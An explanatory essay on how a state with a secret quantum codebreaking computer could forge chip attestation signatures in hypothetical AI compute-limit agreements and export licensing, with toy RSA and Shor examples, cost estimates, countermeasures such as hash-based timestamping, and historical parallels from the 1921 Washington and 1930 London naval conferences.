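# Secret quantum codebreaking by a state and trust in the verification of AI agreements

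## Chip attestation, digital signatures and the quantum threat to them

Chip attestation is a signed report that identifies a chip and the software or settings it is running. Cloud customers use it to check rented machines, and some researchers have proposed that governments use it to check each other's promises about artificial intelligence. The report carries a digital signature, a number that only the owner of a private key should be able to make and that anyone can check with the matching public key. A cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC), meaning one large and reliable enough to break the public-key cryptography in use today, would let someone without the private key forge the signature. No government or company has publicly shown such a machine, but a state that had built one in secret could use it to forge attestation reports.

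Suppose State A, the holder, secretly has a cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC). It has agreed with State B that neither will use more than a fixed amount of computing power to train any one AI model. Their data centres exchange chip attestations, and each government checks the other's. State B is the relying state, because it still treats the signatures on the attestations as proof. Separately, an exporter licenses AI chips to foreign buyers on condition that the chips keep attesting where they are and what they are used for. When one party accuses another of cheating, State C, the third party, has to judge the dispute on evidence it did not collect. The attestations, together with any measurements and inspections that support them, form a verification regime.

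The three states, their agreement and State A's machine are fictional, but chips that sign reports are sold commercially, and the licensing rules in the story are close to American law.

### A signature small enough to check by hand

RSA, a signature scheme from the 1970s, needs only multiplication and remainders, so a toy key can show all of it. The public key is a pair of numbers, n = 3233 and e = 17. Messages are numbers too. To check a signature s on a message m, raise s to the power 17, divide by 3233 and keep the remainder. The signature is valid if the remainder equals the message:

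s^e mod n = m

In this example, the message is 2790 and the signature is 65. Squaring 65 and keeping the remainder after division by 3233 gives 992. Repeating this step three times gives 1232, 1547 and then 789, so 789 is the remainder of 65^16. Multiplying 789 by 65 gives 51,285, which leaves a remainder of 2790 when divided by 3233. This matches the message, so the signature is valid, and anyone who has the public key can confirm it.

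Producing the 65 requires a private exponent, d, which is calculated from the prime factors of n. Here 3233 = 61 × 53. Subtracting one from each factor and multiplying the results gives 60 × 52 = 3120. The exponent d is the number that, multiplied by 17, leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 3120. That number is 2753, since 17 × 2753 = 46,801 = 15 × 3120 + 1. Raising 2790 to the power 2753 and taking the remainder on division by 3233 gives 65. Anyone who has 2753 can sign any message the key allows, and the signature will be identical to the rightful owner's.

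Anyone can factor 3233 with a pencil, but a standard RSA key has an n of 617 digits, and nobody has published a way to factor a well-chosen number of that size on ordinary computers in any useful time. The scheme's security depends entirely on this difficulty. Someone who could factor n could compute the private key from the public one, without stealing it or waiting for a leak. A private key obtained this way is a derived key.

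Real devices sign a hash of the message, a short fingerprint that a hash function computes from a file of any length. Most of them use elliptic curves instead of RSA. An elliptic curve has a rule for adding two points to get a third. The private key is a whole number d, and the public key is the point Q = dG, which is the result of adding together d copies of a fixed starting point G. Computing Q from d is quick because repeated doubling reduces the work to a few hundred steps. No one has published a practical method for computing d from Q on ordinary computers at the key sizes that chips use.

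### One attestation, from challenge to root key

Suppose State B wants to check one GPU, the type of processor that does most AI training, in a data centre in State A. This example uses an NVIDIA GPU because NVIDIA's procedure is the best documented.

State B's verifier first sends a nonce, a random number it has never used before. The GPU must include this number in its answer, which stops State A from replaying last month's accurate report.

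According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the hardware produces a signed measurement of the software loaded at launch. Each measurement is a hash, so changing one bit of the firmware produces a different value. The GPU puts the measurements and the nonce into a report and signs it.

According to *EnclaveX* (2026), a study of confidential AI systems, a GPU of NVIDIA's Hopper generation signs its attestation reports with a new key that it makes at each boot from measurements of the boot hardware. It signs the public half of that key with a permanent device identity key embedded in the chip. State B therefore receives a report signed with a key it has never seen, along with the identity key's signature on that key.

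A certificate is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular device or organisation. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of NVIDIA's system, describes a chain of five certificates. The GPU supplies the certificates for its attestation key and its device identity. NVIDIA's driver software supplies the other three, for the provisioning authority, the chip model and the root. The root key is the manufacturer's signing key, and it certifies every chip's own key, either directly or through intermediate keys. The root certificate is signed with its own key, so no higher key can confirm that it is authentic. The verifier therefore ignores the driver's copy and uses one it already holds, because a tampered driver could supply a false root.

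The verifier checks the certificate chain, queries an online NVIDIA service to see whether any certificate has been revoked, and then checks the signature on the report. Its output, listed in NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, includes whether the nonce matched, the hardware model, the device's identifier and whether secure boot and debugging were on. The revocation service's reply also has its own nonce and signature, so State B gets another signature at every step where it might have asked for some other kind of evidence.

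A standard attestation report lacks two things that the imaginary agreement and licence need: a count of training operations and the chip's location. The attested software would have to keep the count itself. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that NVIDIA's mechanism proves a fused identity and the state of the firmware, but not where the machine physically is. A verifier can put an upper limit on the chip's distance by timing its reply, because no signal travels faster than light. The verifier also needs the signature to tie the reply to the licensed chip, since the timing applies to whatever machine answered.

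### Which algorithms the chips use

Switch trays connect the GPUs in NVIDIA's GB200 racks to one another. In NVIDIA's published table for these trays, every attesting part, from the board controller to the network switch, signs with ECDSA, the standard elliptic-curve signature, using the P-384 curve and the SHA-384 hash. NVIDIA (2025), a document on network devices last updated in December 2025, lists the same signature and hash algorithms.

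The newest parts appear to be only partly protected against quantum attack. ConnectX-9, a network card for large AI clusters, checks its firmware at start-up and before updates with what NVIDIA describes as a hybrid of post-quantum and traditional cryptography. A post-quantum signature is designed to resist both ordinary and quantum computers, and a hybrid scheme pairs one with a traditional signature. This protects the card against false firmware, but the card's own reports may not have the same protection. In the same manual, the entry under the heading for post-quantum cryptography reads "TBD". According to NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, both ConnectX-9 and the new NVLink6 switch attest through version 1.1 of SPDM, the protocol a component uses to hand over its measurements. That version dates from 2020, four years before the American standards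 body NIST settled its first post-quantum signature standards. NVIDIA explains that ConnectX-9 has a chain of six certificates and that the key at the bottom signs the measurements. This last signature is most likely still an elliptic-curve one.

These documents cover the switches and network cards around the GPU. The GPU's own identity key probably uses an elliptic curve too, since everything else in the rack does, but that is an assumption.

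Replacement has started, but slowly. NIST finished its standard for ML-DSA, a post-quantum signature scheme, in August 2024. It has proposed deprecating the weaker RSA and elliptic-curve keys by 2030 and disallowing all quantum-vulnerable algorithms by 2035. *AI-Assisted Design of a Post-Quantum Cryptographic Accelerator* (2026) compares these dates with the life of the hardware, since roots of trust and signing devices stay in the field for a decade or more and nobody can patch them remotely. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry body, has added post-quantum algorithms to its specification for the TPM, a small security chip found in most servers. Whether they reach machines depends on the chip makers, as *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* (2026) notes, and an ML-DSA signature takes about five times as many processor cycles as an elliptic-curve one. The engineering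 looks feasible. *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (2026) cites a 2024 conference paper that demonstrates post-quantum attestation on processors using RISC-V, an open chip design. Still, a GPU made in 2026 with an elliptic-curve identity fused into it may well still be using that identity in 2036.

### What a quantum computer breaks and what it leaves intact

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor published a quantum algorithm that factors large numbers, and the toy key is big enough to show how it gets in. Take the powers of 3 and keep their remainders on division by 3233: 3, 9, 27, 81 and so on. After 260 steps the sequence returns to 1 and starts again. Now look halfway, at the 130th power, where the remainder is 794. Its square leaves 1, so 794² − 1, which is 793 × 795, must be a multiple of 3233. And 793 = 13 × 61, while 795 = 15 × 53. Both secret factors have dropped out.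 (Some starting numbers fail. The powers of 2 repeat every 780 steps, but the halfway remainder is 3232, which gives nothing away, and one simply tries another number.)

A laptop can easily do every part of this, at any key size, except find the length of the cycle, which was 260 in the example. For a 617-digit n, the cycle can be too long for any ordinary computer to step through. A quantum computer can hold a great many powers in a single combined state and make them interfere, like overlapping waves, so that measuring the state is likely to give a result that reveals the cycle's length. It works by detecting the repetition in RSA, although popular accounts often say that it tries every key at once.

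With elliptic curves, adding multiples of G and Q also produces a repeating pattern, and the spacing of the repeats depends on the private number d. The quantum routine that breaks RSA can find this spacing too, so it can also break ECDSA on P-384. This would take a machine far larger and more reliable than any shown publicly. The attacker needs only the public key to start, and every attestation gives the verifier certificates that contain the public keys.

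Elliptic curves and RSA are also the usual ways for two computers that have never been in contact to agree on a secret key, which they then use to encrypt their traffic. A holder of a codebreaking quantum computer who had recorded the opening exchange could work out the key and read everything that followed.

A CRQC could not break the shared-key cipher itself. Ciphers such as AES scramble data in many rounds, and using them does not involve publishing a number with a hidden cycle from which the key could be computed. Nor does using hash functions. The best general quantum attack known against either is Grover's search algorithm, which finds one item among N in roughly √N steps, where an ordinary search needs about N. It cuts the trials needed to find a 256-bit AES key from 2^256 to 2^128, a number with 39 digits, and those needed to match a given SHA-384 hash from 2^384 to 2^192. Both searches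 would still be infeasible. If two parties exchanged their AES key by courier and never by public-key methods, a CRQC would not let an attacker read their messages.

An attestation therefore breaks only at its signature. With a derived signing key, State A could copy the approved firmware's fingerprint into a report, add State B's nonce and sign it. State A could not write cheating firmware with the same fingerprint, because the hash function would remain secure, but it would not need to.

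Post-quantum signatures such as ML-DSA rely on different mathematical problems, and nobody has published a comparable weakness in them. This does not prove that no such weakness exists.

### Who relies on attestation in December 2026

Attestation came out of cloud computing. A company that rents GPUs may not want the cloud provider to read its data or its model, and attestation lets it check that the protective features are on before it uploads anything. NVIDIA says the racks of its current Vera Rubin generation come with hardware-level attestation.

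Export control is the newer use of attestation. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA said it would require "neoclouds" (younger firms that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). A program on the customer's servers collects data and sends it to an NVIDIA cloud service. On Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but not the older Hopper chips, the software also provides cryptographic attestation of the components and their configuration, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). Operators can then show the US Commerce Department's export control enforcer, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which chips they have and where they are.

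The location comes from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that this is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That would be enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China but not one warehouse from the next. NVIDIA has given no start date for the requirement and, as TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes, no penalties for ignoring it. The company also plans physical inspections after delivery, so it will not rely on the signed report alone.

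Congress may soon make the supplier's condition law. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require advanced AI chips sent abroad to carry some mechanism for tracking location or monitoring inventory. By early December, the last committee chairman whose consent was needed had agreed to let the act into the annual defence bill, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The defence bill had not yet passed, but Congress has passed one every year for half a century.

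It is unclear how much the act would rely on digital signatures. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee approved in March. The required "chip security mechanism" could be software, firmware, hardware or something physical, periodic on-site audits would count, and Commerce would have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) adds that this version did not require companies to build in location tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists "company attestations" among the options, which presumably means a firm's word about its own stock rather than a report signed by a chip. A chip maker might comply through audits and spreadsheets, or by pinging chips that sign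 their replies with their own keys, and only the second method would be vulnerable to a CRQC.

Commerce has also acted on its own, with a rule on remote access in force since 19 November. eTeknix's *NVIDIA Requires Cloud AI Providers to Reveal GPU Locations* summarises the rule as requiring a licence to ship advanced AI chips to any data centre that serves customers in countries barred from buying them. An exporter therefore has to vouch for the chips' use, which is the second condition in the imaginary licence, as well as their location.

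Chip attestation has been proposed for use in treaties. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors what goes in and out. The second processor would sign claims that other states could check, for instance that a model took less than a stated amount of computing to train, and could refuse to run large jobs without a valid licence. If anyone opened the case, the device would erase its private key. This would protect the key from theft, but not from someone who computes it elsewhere without touching the case.

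Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, treat security features inside the chip as one of six layers of checking, alongside network taps, power sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work. They expect that the layers that depend on hardware could be circumvented until much more research is done, and they are as concerned about ordinary tampering and untrusted suppliers as about quantum attacks.

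No international agreement publicly in force appears to rely on chip attestation. The closest parallel is NVIDIA's requirement for foreign neoclouds, under which a national export authority will look at evidence that includes signed reports from chips. State B's trust in such reports is hypothetical, since nobody has yet built a regime that would depend on it.

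## Forged evidence and what a valid signature still proves

A valid signature on a report attributed to a chip in State A proves only that whoever signed it had the chip's private key or could compute it. Smugglers, dishonest customers of the exporter and State B cannot compute the key unless State A does it for them, so the signature still protects against forgery by any of them as well as it did before. But State B can no longer be sure that State A, the other party to the agreement, did not write the report itself.

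### The root key, the device key and the licence key

With the derived root key, State A could generate keys on an ordinary computer and falsely certify that they belong to chips the manufacturer made, even if no such chips exist. It could fill a declared data centre with imaginary GPUs that always report approved firmware, or give a real GPU a second identity. Deriving a key between the root and the chip would allow the same forgery on a smaller scale. In the hierarchy that NVIDIA publishes for the security chips in its switch trays, the root certifies an intermediate key held at headquarters, which certifies keys at the manufacturing facilities, which in turn certify the devices. With a derived facility key, State A could invent devices from that facility only.

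A derived device key supports a narrower statement about a real chip, such as "GPU number so-and-so is running this firmware with these settings." *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* explains that the GPU's attestation key depends on its firmware. Someone who derived only that key could therefore sign reports for that chip only in that firmware state. With the chip's permanent identity key, State A could certify a new attestation key and report any firmware state it liked. Either key covers only one chip, but State B has that chip in its records and its inspectors may have seen it.

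The verifier also relies on another set of signatures. It downloads reference files from NVIDIA that list the acceptable measurements, and these files have their own certificate chain. If State A derived a key in that chain and got a false file to the verifier, a real chip running altered firmware could report that firmware accurately and still pass.

The licence-signing key differs from the others because a machine acts on its signatures, often without an official checking them. Baker and colleagues describe a variant of the licensed chips proposed by Petrie and colleagues, in which the chips slow themselves down unless the verifier keeps sending signed confirmation of compliance, so that any data centre breaking the rules soon becomes useless. If State A derived the licence key, it could sign this confirmation itself, falsely showing that the authority permits the activity, and its hidden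 data centre would carry on at full speed.

Baker and colleagues also sketch a milder arrangement, in which a few of the inspected state's own chips approve the licences and the other side monitors everything going in and out of them. The monitoring state has no veto but knows about every licence. A derived key would defeat this as well, because the licences could then come from a computer that nobody was monitoring. Requiring several governments to sign, as Petrie and colleagues suggest for changes to the chips' rules, would not help much either, because if all their keys were vulnerable, State A would just have more keys to derive.

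### Hiding a violation, inventing a licence and framing a rival

Suppose State A wants to use 100,000 chips to train a model above the agreed limit. If State B relies only on signed reports, State A can hide the whole project by forging them. Hiding it is hard if State B has other evidence, because State A must then forge a response to every challenge for months and keep the forgeries consistent with one another and with everything else State B can observe.

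The obvious difficulty for State A is electricity. A current data-centre GPU draws roughly a kilowatt, so 100,000 of them use about 100 megawatts, not counting cooling. Baker and colleagues propose comparing measured power with what the declared work should need. They also propose having trusted chips re-run random segments of the declared training to check whether they reproduce the claimed results. A derived key does not help State A with either check. State A can use the key to sign a false account of a training run, but it cannot make the re-run produce matching numbers.

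Codebreaking also cannot supply staff who will back up the forged evidence. The data centre's engineers, technicians and managers would know what it was really doing, and State B might interview them or hear from a whistleblower. Baker and colleagues are unsure how well whistleblower programmes would work, since that depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they stay.

Inspectors can also check for the chips themselves, since GPUs that exist only in forged records would leave empty racks. Baker and colleagues propose tracking random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction, checking where they are and who owns them. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* proposes identifying an individual GPU by small timing differences in its hardware, without using a manufacturer's key. Deriving the manufacturer's key would not give State A a chip with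 the right timings.

None of this helps if the other evidence depends on the same kind of signature. If a power meter signs its readings with an elliptic-curve key, for example, State A could derive that key too.

An invented licence has a different weakness, because the issuer knows what it has issued. This is true whether the licence benefits State A or a company abroad that State A wants to help. If the exporter's government has 40 licences in its ledger and auditors find 41 in use, the signature on the extra one will not protect it for long. The forgery lasts only until someone compares the licences in use with the ledger. Chips that check licences offline make that comparison harder, because they never report back to the ledger.

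State A could similarly help a foreign buyer by forging the reports that keep a real licence valid. The exporter required the chips to keep attesting to their location. If someone had shipped them elsewhere, a server left in the licensed building could send forged replies in their place, quickly enough to pass the location check. Checking the signatures on those replies would not reveal that the chips were gone, but a visit to the building would.

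Framing a rival is far easier, because State A needs only a few incriminating documents, not a data centre, staff or months of consistent reports. It already has the public keys of State B's chips, because State B sends the certificates containing them whenever it answers a challenge. By deriving a handful of the matching private keys, State A could forge reports showing State B's chips running unapproved firmware or, if future chips count their own operations, exceeding the limit.

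Power readings and staff can expose a real violation that State A is hiding. If State A instead invents a violation by State B, State B has to show that there was no extra power use and that there were no witnesses. It can do so only if someone trustworthy was recording power use at the time, because a meter installed after the accusation can't measure earlier use. State B may also have to open sites it considers secret. State C should ask why the accusation rests on signatures alone, but a government that has relied on signatures for years may not think to ask.

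### One run for the root key, years for the chips

If State A needed 10 minutes to derive each key, it would take about 694 days to derive the keys of 100,000 chips one after another, but only 10 minutes to derive the root key.

The assumption can be checked against a detailed estimate from Google's quantum computing group. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) estimates what it would take to break a 256-bit key on the curve that Bitcoin uses. The running time depends mostly on the number of Toffoli gates, the most resource-intensive elementary operation in the calculation. One version of the method needs 70 million gates and another needs 90 million. The group allows about 15 microseconds per gate, so breaking a key would take 18 or 23 minutes.

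The paper also gives a shorter time of 9 or 12 minutes. The first half of the calculation depends only on the curve, so the machine can do it in advance and wait for a public key to appear. This would help someone trying to steal a bitcoin payment before the network records it. Preparing in advance doesn't by itself speed up work on a queue of 100,000 keys, because the machine would have to prepare again for each key. However, the paper also describes an earlier technique that reuses the prepared state for several keys, nine in its example. Nine keys would then need one first half and nine second halves, or 10 halves instead of 18, which would cut the time per key from 18 minutes to about 10. The round figure is therefore about right for bulk work on 256-bit keys. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026), an overview from November, still lists the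 Google estimate for keys of this length.

NVIDIA's published tables, though, show 384-bit keys. Google's group withheld its circuits, the step-by-step designs for the calculation, and published a cryptographic proof that it had them. Three months later, *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) presented an open design that needs similar resources, so the estimate can be scaled up. The calculation consists almost entirely of adding points on the curve. A 256-bit key takes 28 additions. A 384-bit key would take about 44, and each would need roughly 2.25 times as much computation, because the work per addition grows with the square of the key length.

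Bitcoin's curve is also easier to attack because its prime number has a special form that simplifies the arithmetic. The version of Schrottenloher's circuit that works for any prime needs about 84 million Toffoli gates at 256 bits. Scaling that to 384 bits gives about 285 million gates, which would take 71 minutes at Google's speed. The machine would also need about 50% more qubits, the units in which a quantum computer stores data.

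Babbush and colleagues estimate that quantum computers built from trapped ions or neutral atoms take 100 to 1,000 times as long over each basic operation as Google's superconducting type. *Computing 256-bit elliptic curve discrete logarithms in 26 days* (Häner, Tripier and colleagues, 2026) gives that time for a trapped-ion machine with 20,000 qubits.

| Assumed machine and key | One key | 100,000 keys, one after another |
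|---|---|---|
| Round figure | 10 minutes | 694 days |
| Superconducting, 256-bit, no reuse (Babbush and colleagues) | 18 minutes | 3.4 years |
| Superconducting, 384-bit, no reuse (scaled from Schrottenloher) | 71 minutes | 13.5 years |
| Trapped-ion, 256-bit (Häner and colleagues) | 26 days | about 7,100 years |

Other designs fall in between. According to *ECDSA.Fail* (2026), a neutral-atom machine with about 26,000 qubits, using the design in *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026), could break a 256-bit key within days. If a licensing authority signed with RSA instead, breaking a standard 2048-bit key would take an estimated 3.14 days, according to *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026). Nobody has publicly built any of these machines, and published estimates have been falling, so the actual time per key could easily be several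 times longer or shorter.

That error would hardly matter for the root key, which stays in use for many years. Even the trapped-ion machine, which would take perhaps three months to break a 384-bit key, would be fast enough. State A would then no longer need the quantum computer. It could copy the private key to a laptop and sign as many certificates as it wanted.

The time needed to break each key matters a good deal for the chips' own keys, because State B could record every chip's public identity key on delivery and accept reports only from keys on that list. State A could not then use a newly certified key, even one with a valid root signature, and would have to derive the private key for each listed key, one at a time. With a single superconducting machine and 384-bit keys, that could take 13.5 years, or about seven and a half with the reuse technique, and by then the chips would probably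 be scrap. Ten machines using that technique would take about nine months. The list therefore makes it fairly hard to hide a very large violation, but it hardly hinders framing, which requires only a few of the listed keys.

### A fresh challenge convinces only the state that sent it

A matching nonce, the random number in State B's challenge, shows that someone made the report after State B sent the challenge. The signature was supposed to show who made it, but it no longer does, because State A's machine can forge signatures.

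State B is still better placed than State C. Suppose State B produces a transcript six months later and says it caught one of State A's chips running forbidden software. State C sees a nonce, a report and a valid signature. It was not there when State B chose the nonce, so it cannot tell whether the nonce came before or after the report, or whether there was any challenge at all. Before quantum computers, this gap was tolerable because State B could not sign with the key of a chip in State A, so State C could at least conclude that the chip had signed the report at some point.

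State C can no longer draw that conclusion either once it has to allow that an accuser might own a CRQC. An accuser with a derived key can write both sides of the conversation and produce a record that is bit-for-bit identical to that of a real one. In the imaginary case, State B's transcript is honest and State A's would be invented, but State C cannot tell this from the files. If State A produces a transcript against State B, even State B's government may be unsure whether it is real, because it knows that it ordered no violation but might not know whether one of its own companies cheated.

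State C could choose the nonce itself, or have State B deposit it in a sealed envelope before sending it. State C would then also know that the report was fresh, but it still would not know whether a chip had signed it. Location checks that time the reply also leave State C in doubt, because only the party that measures the time knows that the measurement is real.

### Old signatures need a date that someone else fixed

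A valid signature doesn't prove when a report was signed, because the signer writes the date. If State A derives the key of one of State B's chips in 2031, it can sign a report dated 2028, and the signature will be as valid as any that the chip made in 2028. The chip may have been scrapped by then, which leaves nothing to inspect. All the older reports signed with that key become doubtful at once, including the true ones.

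Something other than the signature has to show that a report existed before anyone could have forged it. A hash can do this because a CRQC does not break hash functions. State B could put each day's reports into one file, compute its SHA-384 hash, and print the hash's 96 characters in a newspaper or lodge them with State C. Nobody can later make a different file that matches the hash, so any report in the file must have existed by that day. A report dated 2028 that State A first produces in 2031 will not be in any file hashed in 2028. State C could reasonably ask why State A held the report for three years without depositing a hash of it.

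A commercial timestamp does not help if the company signs it with an elliptic-curve key, since State A could derive that key as well. A public blockchain may be more reliable, depending on how it orders its records. Bitcoin uses proof-of-work, in which computers compete to find hashes with a rare property, and Babbush and colleagues consider this immune to quantum attack. A hash placed in Bitcoin's record should therefore remain reliable evidence of its date, even though the signatures that protect the coins would fail. Ethereum relies on validators' signatures, and Babbush and colleagues warn that an attacker who compromised more than half of the validators could rewrite a long stretch of its history.

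Secrecy weakens even a well-kept archive, because a report's date helps only if it is earlier than the first working CRQC. If State A had announced when its machine first worked, everyone could trust the reports dated before then and re-examine the rest. With the machine secret, State B may be able to prove that a report existed on 3 May 2029 without knowing whether the machine was already running. If the machine is later discovered, the archive becomes useful again to the extent that anyone can establish when the machine first worked.

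### Could State A do all this by opening the chips?

A sceptic might argue that State A doesn't need a quantum computer to forge evidence, because it has 100,000 of these chips in its own buildings. It can take them apart in a laboratory, ruining a few hundred if necessary, until it extracts the keys or makes the chips misreport. Baker and colleagues call the track record of hardware security features mixed at best, since individual researchers with small budgets have defeated those of leading companies.

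For hiding State A's own violations, most of this is right. A regime that trusts chips in the hands of the party it is checking was already taking a large risk, and a CRQC adds to it without creating it. It would still make some difference. State A would have no opened cases or wiped keys to explain to inspectors. Extraction is also work on one chip at a time, and each success yields only that chip's key. (A flaw shared by every chip of a model could change this, if it let State A make them all misreport through software.)

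The objection is much weaker for keys that State A does not possess. State B's chips are in State B's data centres, the licensing key is presumably under guard in another country, and NVIDIA manages its root key through an internal service. State A could try to steal these keys using spies or bribed employees, as states do. But each key would need a separate operation that could be discovered, whereas a CRQC needs only the public keys, which State A already has or can easily get. This difference matters most for framing a rival, because that requires the rival's keys, which State A cannot get by opening its own chips.

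The government with legal authority over the chip maker might not need a CRQC to exploit the root key. It could order the company to certify false keys or place someone on its staff. Baker and colleagues raise the problem of untrusted suppliers particularly for agreements between the United States and China. That government would still lack State B's licensing key and the identity keys already inside State B's chips, unless the manufacturer had kept copies. But it would gain less from a CRQC than a state with no chip manufacturer to pressure.

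## Reading rivals' secrets unnoticed: the Washington Conference and Ultra

The machine that lets State A forge signatures would also let it read any traffic encrypted with a key that two computers had established using RSA or elliptic curves. State A would need only a copy of the traffic. State B would still receive every message intact and on time, and would have no trace of the interception to examine afterwards.

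### What State A would want to read

State B's negotiators have instructions on how far they may concede on the training limit, and its inspectors have plans for which data centre to visit and when. State A already receives attestations from State B's chips, but it does not see how State B assesses the attestations State A sends in return. That assessment includes which GPUs the verifier has flagged, which power readings look odd to the analysts, and which segments of a declared training run they intend to repeat.

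If State A is cheating, State B's file on it would be the most useful thing to read. State A can continue a hidden training run if it learns that State B suspects nothing. If it learns that an engineer at the hidden site has been giving State B information, it can stop the run or look for the engineer.

These things are not all sent the same way. Governments rarely publish which ciphers they use for their most secret communications, so the table below is an estimate.

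| Material | Likely route | Exposure to a CRQC |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiating limits | Government cipher between the capital and its delegation | Low if couriers deliver the keys; high for whatever delegates discuss on ordinary phones and email |
| Inspection plans | Government networks, then airlines, hotels and contractors | Low for the plan, high for the bookings |
| Monitoring data | Commercial internet links from data centres and power meters | High wherever the link still agrees its keys by RSA or elliptic curves |
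| What State B knows about State A | Classified networks, paper and conversation | Low, except for what officials or informants send over ordinary networks |

Tibbetts (2019), in *Quantum Computing and Cryptography*, calls the popular claim that the first country with a codebreaking quantum computer would have unfettered access to its rival's state secrets considerably overstated. The couriered keys in the table are a good reason to agree. Tibbetts worries more about secrets that must be kept for a long time, and treats confidentiality as the only purely long-term property that cryptography protects. That is reasonable for diplomatic cables but less so for a verification regime, where old signatures are evidence and State A could sign new reports with old dates.

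State A could also have started collecting encrypted traffic before its quantum computer worked. Grobman (2020), in *Quantum Computing's Cyber-Threat to National Security*, advises governments to assume that rivals are already storing such traffic to read later. To show how long secrets last, he notes that American archives were still blacking out parts of the Kennedy assassination papers nearly 60 years later. State B can protect its new messages by changing to post-quantum key agreement, as some web browsers and large internet companies have, but this won't protect messages that State A has already copied.

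Reading traffic would be slow, because most modern connections agree on a fresh key each time and each run of the machine opens only one connection. Google's group estimated that a 256-bit key would take 18 minutes, so a single machine could open 80 connections a day. At that speed, if a link between two of State B's offices renewed its key every hour, a day of its traffic would take 24 runs, or about seven hours. The trapped-ion machine that needs 26 days per key would open 14 connections a year. State A would have to choose which connections to open based on who contacted whom and when, and every signing key it derived would leave less machine time for reading.

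### Tokyo's instructions, 1921

American codebreakers once had this advantage at an arms control conference. In November 1921 the main naval powers met in Washington to limit their battleships and aircraft carriers. Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes opened by proposing to scrap many ships, built and half-built, and to stop building new ones. The American and British fleets would be equal, and Japan would have three tons for every five that each of them had. Japan wanted 5-5-3.5 instead of this 5-5-3 ratio.

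Herbert Yardley ran a small codebreaking bureau, the "Black Chamber", for the State Department and the army. Shortly before the conference it broke the Japanese diplomatic code, and over a few months it deciphered or translated nearly 5,000 messages, according to a U.S. Army history. The important one was a telegram of 28 November from Tokyo to its delegation, which Yardley printed ten years later in his memoir, *The American Black Chamber*. Tokyo told the delegates to avoid a clash with Britain and especially with America. If they could not get a ratio of 10 to 7, they should try for 10 to 6.5. If that failed too, they could accept 10 to 6, the same as 5-5-3, provided they got a guarantee that the powers would not strengthen their defences in the Pacific.

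Hughes held out for a ratio of 10 to 6, and in December Japan accepted it. The treaty allowed Britain and the United States 525,000 tons of battleships each and Japan 315,000. The ratio Japan had asked for would have given it 367,500 tons. The extra 52,500 tons equaled one and a half battleships of the largest size the treaty allowed. Naval officers on both sides thought this difference would shape, and perhaps decide, whether Japan could fend off the American fleet, according to Ferris (2016), in *Issues in British and American Signals Intelligence, 1919-1932*.

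Accounts differ on how much the telegram achieved. The NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, credits Yardley's bureau for the United States out-negotiating Japan. Ferris is more doubtful, in a study published by the NSA's own history centre. Japan might have accepted 5-5-3 anyway, because Britain and the United States both demanded it and both had strong bargaining positions. The *New York Times* guessed Japan's breaking point without access to intercepted messages. Japan also did well out of the treaty, because it was the weakest of the three and would have fallen much further behind in a building race. It scrapped far fewer ships than the other two and got the guarantee on Pacific defences that the telegram had set as a condition.

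According to Ferris, Yardley's contribution was to let the Americans know that their rival would give in if they simply held their position. Such knowledge helps negotiators who are tempted to offer more for fear that the other side will walk out, but it only gave Hughes the confidence to keep a position he had already taken. If State A read State B's instructions on the training limit, it would probably benefit in a similar way, getting slightly better terms and worrying less during the talks.

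### What good codebreakers still missed

In 1921, Britain's codebreakers were better than Yardley's but learned less. The Government Code and Cypher School read the major American and Japanese codes, mostly as the messages came in. But Tokyo's key instructions crossed the Pacific and the American continent on cables that Britain could not tap, and Hughes worked out his policy in Washington, so he had no need to telegraph it. State A would have the same problem. A CRQC would not help it read a message that it had not managed to copy, or one that State B's minister had delivered in person.

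The next successful naval conference met in London in 1930, where Britain could intercept all the delegations' messages. It read those of the Americans, French, Italians and Japanese, including messages on the separate channels that Japan's diplomats and admirals used to hide their dealings from each other. Ferris writes that for several weeks the British understood both Japanese factions better than either understood the other. Robert Craigie, the chief British negotiator, used this knowledge to steer the Americans and the Japanese into a compromise on cruisers acceptable to both, and the Americans never suspected his part in it.

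But Britain missed the largest discrepancy. Japan's modern heavy cruisers were about a third heavier than its navy admitted, an excess of some 35,000 tons in all, through either cheating or inexperience in designing them. At the true weights, the ratio in the lighter classes of warship was 5-5-3.8, when the conference had spent months arguing over whether Japan's figure should be 3 or 3.5. Japan's civilian delegates did not know the true weights, so their telegrams could not have revealed them, and someone would have had to measure the ships.

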